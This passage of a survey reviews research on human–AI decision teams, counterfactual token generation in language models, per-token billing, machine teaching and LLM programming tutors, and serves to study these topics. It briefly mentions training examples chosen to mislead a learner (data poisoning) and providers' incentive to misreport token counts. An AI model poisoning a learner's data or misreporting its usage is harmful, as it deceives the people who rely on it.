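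Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, reverse the order by having the person propose a set of answers first, which the system then revises. The system should rarely drop a right answer the person included, and should usually add one the person missed. The two can repeat this over several rounds of conversation, and the person can ignore the system. In simulated medical diagnoses and a study with online workers, the system kept both kinds of failure near the chosen rates. These guarantees cover only the system's sets, so the person can still make a bad final choice. The method also needs the true answer after each case, which a doctor may not discover for years.

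### The evidence on human–AI teams

Outside the group, complementarity has been hard to find. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and attributed the result to their design. The typical study had one session with no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback on the right answers.

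The table shows their estimates of how much the team outperformed its better member, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the team did worse.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Only the estimate for explanations without feedback, −0.31, is clearly different from zero. No study varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. It is also unclear how the findings carry over to language models, according to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the press release for the journal version.

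The reanalysis still challenges the case for forced choice. If people can learn when to trust an algorithm, designers may not have to restrict them. Feedback helps most when it is quick and accurate, as it can be in labelling photographs. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have reoffended, so a system that does not depend on learning is more useful in such cases. A direct test would give people plenty of feedback and then compare free use of advice with forced choice.

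Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, question the goal itself. They make four objections:

- Complementarity has little theory behind it to explain how a person and a machine combine what they know.
- Researchers can measure it only afterwards, once they know the right answers, so it does not tell a doctor whom to believe today.
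- It is relative, so a bad doctor and a bad program can achieve it by being slightly less bad together, and a good average can hide failures for some groups.
- It ignores the size of the gain and what the gain costs in time and effort.

The last objection applies to the wildfire game, where a 2.31% gain over the network requires a person at every step. Prediction sets partly answer the objection about timing, since designers fix the error allowance in advance, but the allowance is also an average and gives little information about an individual patient. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one of several signs that a team is reliable at a given task. This seems a fair use of the group's results, which show that complementarity is possible but do not yet show that it is worth having in a hospital.

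### What would have happened

Counterfactual harm relies on a more general method that the group also applies to past decisions. The method starts with a causal model in which an outcome depends on the situation, the action and random noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. To find what another action would have led to, the researcher works out which noise fits what actually happened, changes the action, and recalculates the outcome with the same noise.

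Suppose that treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 80%. A patient took A and was not cured, which is evidence about whether B would have worked for them. Suppose also that every patient has a hidden number between 0 and 1, and that A works if the number is below 0.6 and B works if it is below 0.8. Because A failed, this patient's number is at least 0.6, so B would have worked only if the number was between 0.6 and 0.8. The chance of that is 50%, compared with 80% for a new patient.

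The answer depends on an assumption that researchers cannot check with data. If B instead works whenever the number is above 0.2, it still cures 80% of patients, but it would certainly have cured this one. The group often uses the Gumbel-Max model, which gives 50% here. In this model, changing the action changes the outcome only if it makes the observed outcome relatively less likely.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez used the model in 2021 to explain sequences of decisions. Their algorithm takes a patient's record and finds which sequence of treatments would have led to the best expected outcome if at most a chosen number of them had been changed. They tried it on records of cognitive behavioural therapy. A therapist could use the result to find sessions worth reviewing, but the result does not prove that the therapist made a mistake, because it depends on the assumed model and on information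 that only became available later.

### Replaying a language model

A language model also combines a calculation with noise. It gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a sampler then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a user changes one word of an answer and lets the model continue, the rest may differ because of the new word or new random draws.

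In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe a way to change a word in a language model's answer and regenerate what follows with the same random numbers. Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. It saves the state of the random number generator at each step so that it can reuse the same numbers later. In their example, a model generates an answer that gives blue, the colour of the sea, as its favourite colour. When they change "blue" to "purple" and draw new random numbers, the rest of the answer thanks the user for asking. When they reuse the old numbers, it describes purple as the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original answer.

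They tested the method on two small open models. They also used it to look for bias by changing a person's demographic group and observing what else changed. This resembles the test for disparate treatment, but it examines a text instead of a loan decision.

The similarity between the two texts comes partly from the method. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that the model first produced. The method may therefore keep a word that a change of meaning should have replaced. It also requires the saved random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), an independent paper built on the same model, instead infers noise that could have produced a given text.

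In 2025 Gomez Rodriguez's group used shared noise to compare different models. Suppose one model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and another 70%. With separate noise, the difference between them in a single trial has a variance of 0.37. If shared noise makes the better model succeed whenever the worse one does, the variance falls to 0.09, and a researcher needs only about a quarter as many trials for the same precision. Real models' successes do not overlap this completely, so the saving is usually smaller.

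### Paying by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge per token, but the customer sees only the text and a token count. The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might produce "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the provider reports "un", "hap" and "py" and charges for three tokens instead of two.

Gomez Rodriguez's group showed in 2025 that charging by the token gives providers an incentive to overcharge by misreporting how many tokens a model used, and that customers would struggle to notice. Publishing the model's token probabilities would make false reports harder to construct, but the group found a simple procedure that still produced plausible ways to split the same text into more tokens. The work does not show that any provider overcharges in this way.

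The group proposes charging per character, because customers can count characters themselves. This would remove the incentive to misreport how a visible answer was split into tokens, but it would not help with the hidden reasoning that many models produce before answering, since customers pay for that text without seeing it.

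## Algorithms that choose what to teach, 2018 to 2026

### Two examples instead of a thousand

A short list of possible diagnoses can help a doctor with today's patient, but a teacher wants the pupil to manage later without the list. Singla's group treats this as a problem of choosing examples. Ordinary machine learning starts from data and looks for the rule behind them, while machine teaching starts from the rule and looks for the data that will lead a learner to it. Teacher and learner can each be a person or a program. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, wrote the teacher's task as

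minimise cost(D), subject to risk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = learn(D)

Here D is the set of examples, and its cost is usually the number of examples. θ̂ is what the learner concludes from them, the risk measures how far that conclusion is from the goal, and ε is the largest error the teacher will accept.

The standard example is a threshold somewhere on a line from 0 to 1. Numbers below it are labeled "no" and numbers above it are labeled "yes", and the learner has to locate it to within 1/1000. With random examples, the gap between the closest examples on either side of the threshold shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so the learner needs on the order of a thousand. A learner who can choose which points to ask about needs only ten answers, because asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A teacher who knows the threshold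 needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above it, at most 1/1000 apart. For a precision of one in a million, the learner needs about a million random examples or about 20 questions, while the teacher still needs two examples.

The same mathematics describes training examples chosen to mislead the learner. Singla and Goran Radanovic, another MPI-SWS researcher, have studied this as a safety problem.

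### A wrong picture of the learner

The teacher can be this efficient only if it knows how the learner will react. Suppose a program has to learn θ in the rule y = θx, and the right value is 1. From a single example it estimates θ as xy/(x² + λ), where λ is a setting that pulls estimates towards zero. If λ is 1, the correct example x = 1, y = 1 gives an estimate of only 1/2. A teacher who knows this can exaggerate and present y = 2, which gives exactly 1. But if λ is actually 2, that exaggerated example gives 2/3. Zhu and colleagues note that false examples may raise ethical questions when the learner is a human student.

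*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examined which of a teacher's mistakes about the learner harm teaching most. In the paper, the learner gives every possible rule a score and multiplies that score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the rule. The starting scores represent what the learner already believes.

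If the teacher's estimates of the starting scores are all within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the teacher's target. A wrong estimate of the learning rate does much more harm because the mistake compounds. Suppose the teacher's estimate of η is 0.9 but the true value is 0.5. Based on that estimate, three examples that contradict a wrong rule should reduce the rule's score to a thousandth of its starting value, but the score falls only to an eighth. Devidze and colleagues proved that a wrong estimate of η can leave the learner wrong at least half the time.

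In simulations with pictures of moths and butterflies, teaching algorithms that overestimated the learner's learning rate stopped too early, and those that underestimated it showed far too many examples. This happened mainly because the algorithms relied on their own calculations to decide when to stop. The practical remedy is to test the learner along the way.

### Watching the learner

Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) proved in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that, for the standard models of a learner, a teacher who can see the learner's current guess needs just as many examples as one who cannot. These learners discard every rule that an example contradicts and choose among the rest by a fixed order of preference. Whatever the learner's current guess, the teacher has to eliminate every other rule that the learner ranks at least as high as the correct one, so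 the teacher can choose all the examples in advance.

People seem to learn by adjusting the guess they already have. Chen and colleagues asked 215 online workers to draw one or two rectangles on a grid to enclose all the green cells and none of the blue ones, and then to redraw them after some cells had changed. When people had to draw two rectangles at first and could then switch to one, they kept two 89% of the time. They also preferred small movements, although the software may have encouraged this by letting them drag the edges.

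A teacher can teach such learners with fewer examples by watching their guesses and adapting to them. If a learner thinks there are two rectangles when there is only one, the teacher can first show cells that make the learner drop the wrong rectangle, and then correct the position of the other. A teacher who cannot see the guesses may have to go through nearly all the cells in the learner's original rectangles. In a test with 200 people, the adaptive teacher needed the fewest examples. Its advantage was large when learners had to go from two rectangles to one, but small when the goal was two rectangles.

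*Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which Gomez Rodriguez co-wrote, presents a program that decides which flashcard to show next. The program uses a memory model in which the chance of remembering a word halves after a certain time, and this half-life grows with practice. For a difficult card, the half-life is eight steps after one correct answer and just under three after one wrong answer. Before each step, the program calculates how much each card would raise the learner's expected recall of all the words over the whole session, and picks the card with the largest gain.

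Eighty people used the program or one of three simpler methods to learn 15 German words in 40 steps. The program raised the share of words known by 57 percentage points. Always showing the word a person was most likely to have forgotten raised it by 49 points, and a fixed rotation or random order raised it by 46 or 47. Among 320 people learning to recognise animals, the program's gain was 48 points, compared with 41 for the best alternative. Most of that advantage came from rare species.

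The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. For German, the method's advantage over the best alternative was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the analysis treated each person's 15 answers as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. People also took the final test straight after a session of about 25 minutes, which left little time for the forgetting that the method is meant to reduce.

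### Exercises for beginners

Flashcards are of little use for open-ended tasks such as programming. The group's work on such tasks began with block-based coding, in which beginners snap together commands such as "move" and "turn left" to steer a figure through a grid. *Synthesizing Tasks for Block-based Programming* (2020) presents a method that creates new exercises from an existing exercise and its solution. It varies the commands in the solution within logical limits, for instance by deleting a "move" or changing it to "turn right", and then builds a new grid that the changed program solves. The new puzzle looks different to the pupil but requires similar ideas.

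*Synthesizing a Progression of Subtasks for Block-Based Visual Programming Tasks* (2023) describes a way to break up programming exercises that are too hard to attempt in one go. It derives smaller tasks from how the exercise's solution runs on the grid. Each task should make sense as an exercise by itself, the difficulty should rise gradually, and working through the series should make people more likely to solve the original. In an online study, the researchers tested whether the smaller tasks helped novices do so.

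### Language models as tutors

Language models made it possible to comment on a pupil's own program. *Generative AI for Programming Education* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 and two human tutors on 25 faulty Python programs that people had submitted to a practice website. The table shows how often each produced work that met all the quality criteria or, for grading, gave marks that matched a human evaluator's on every criterion.

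| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Human tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 68% | 88% | 100% |
| Give a hint and explain the error | 18% | 66% | 92% |
| Grade the program | 10% | 16% | 52% |
| Complete a half-written program | 38% | 64% | 82% |
| Explain one line of a correct program | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| Invent a simpler exercise with the same error | 10% | 22% | 74% |

GPT-4 was better at programming than at teaching. Its repairs changed almost twice as much of the pupil's code as the tutors' did, and its new exercises were usually sound but reproduced the pupil's type of error only 40% of the time. The tutors also evaluated the work, though not their own, and they agreed on the exact mark for only about half the programs, so the correct grade was often uncertain.

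These results are now out of date. By late 2026, language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they should rarely fail on errors in beginners' programs of 4 to 31 lines. Their programming ability does not show how well they choose what to tell a pupil and what to leave out.

### A weaker model in the pupil's seat

GPT-4's hints were wrong too often to use unchecked, so the group looked for a way to filter them. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which GPT-4 first receives the faulty program, a test the program fails and, if possible, a corrected version. GPT-4 then writes a detailed explanation of the error and a one-sentence hint that leaves the repair to the pupil.

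GPT-3.5, the weaker model, simulates the pupil. It tries to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. The system shows the hint only if the explanation does not reduce the number of successes and either at least five of the ten attempts with it succeed or it raises the success rate by at least 25 percentage points. In one case, successes rose from two to six, and the system showed the hint. In another, three explanations in a row reduced successes to zero, from eight, six and five without them, and the system showed nothing. GPT-3.5 is also instructed to stop if it assesses an explanation as wrong or confusing, so the check depends partly on that assessment.

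A stronger model is a worse stand-in for a student when testing hints. When GPT-4 played the student, it often fixed the program even though the explanation was wrong, so more bad hints passed. A weaker model depends more on the explanation, so its success is better evidence that the explanation helped.

On 79 programs from three sets of exercises, about 95% to 98% of the hints that passed were good, compared with about 92% of the human tutors' hints. But the system gave no hint for between an eighth and a quarter of the programs, while the tutors had to comment on every program, including the hardest. Experts judged the hints, and no pupils used them.

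### When the hint fails

*Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to share the work of helping students between AI and people, who are still needed when the AI cannot help. The student decides which cases go to a person, whereas the model made that decision in early systems by the group's colleagues in Kaiserslautern. The paper won a best paper award at SIGCSE TS 2026, a conference on computing education.

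While working on an exercise, a student can press a button for a hint about planning, debugging or improving the code. The system allows three debugging hints, one planning hint and one improvement hint per question, to discourage students from relying on it too much. The student can describe the problem before GPT-4o writes the hint, and rate the hint afterwards. If the hint was unhelpful, the student can pass the question to an instructor, who sees the code, the hint and the student's notes, but not the student's name.

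Phung and colleagues used the system in a four-week online course on Python for data science at the University of Michigan, with 82 students and 14 programming questions. The results were as follows:

- 71 students requested 673 hints and rated 146 of them, or 22%, as unhelpful.
- Nine students passed on 16 of those 146 cases to the instructor, all of them about debugging.
- A hint took about 20 seconds. The instructor's answer took 13.5 hours on average, mostly because the instructor was offline, and about 18 minutes once the instructor had opened the request.
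- Students kept coding while they waited, but solved only four of the 16 problems before the answer came.
- The instructor's answer met all the quality criteria in seven of the 16 cases.

Most surprisingly, when the AI's hint had been incorrect, six of the instructor's seven answers also fell short. In an earlier experiment elsewhere, teaching assistants revised AI-drafted feedback, and some overlooked its mistakes. The Michigan instructor knew that the hint had failed, which should have prevented such complacency, but the problems GPT-4o got wrong were apparently hard for a person too. The study used one instructor and 16 cases, and one of the paper's authors judged the answers, so the result is a warning rather than an estimate of how good instructors are.

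Students probably passed so few questions on to instructors largely because of the long wait. Even with faster answers, an instructor could correct a bad hint only if the student first recognised it as bad, and a beginner may rate a plausible but wrong hint as helpful.

### Help now and learning later

Even a correct hint can do harm if it replaces effort that a pupil would have learned from. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version that used teachers' notes to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutoring version by 127%. In an exam without AI, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower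 than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

Singla's systems resemble the tutoring version because they limit the number of hints and try not to reveal the solution. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that they harm or improve learning. Students who used the tutoring version did far better during practice, but not clearly better in the exam.

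The group's studies do not settle the matter, because none of those described here measured lasting learning. The flashcard study came closest, with an unaided test immediately after the lesson. The hint filter measures whether a simulated pupil can repair the program at hand, the same kind of success that was misleading in the Turkish classrooms. Phung and colleagues acknowledge that the Michigan study did not measure long-term performance. Course marks would have been little use for comparison, since students could resubmit their work and most got full marks. An earlier classroom study by the same researchers linked AI hints to better performance, but the link could also arise because keener students use the hints differently. A convincing test would randomly assign students to work with or without the hints and examine them weeks later without help.

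In 2026 the group also turned to human–AI co-creativity, with a workshop and a tutorial at two AI conferences. In co-creative work, a teacher can no longer assume a single known goal.
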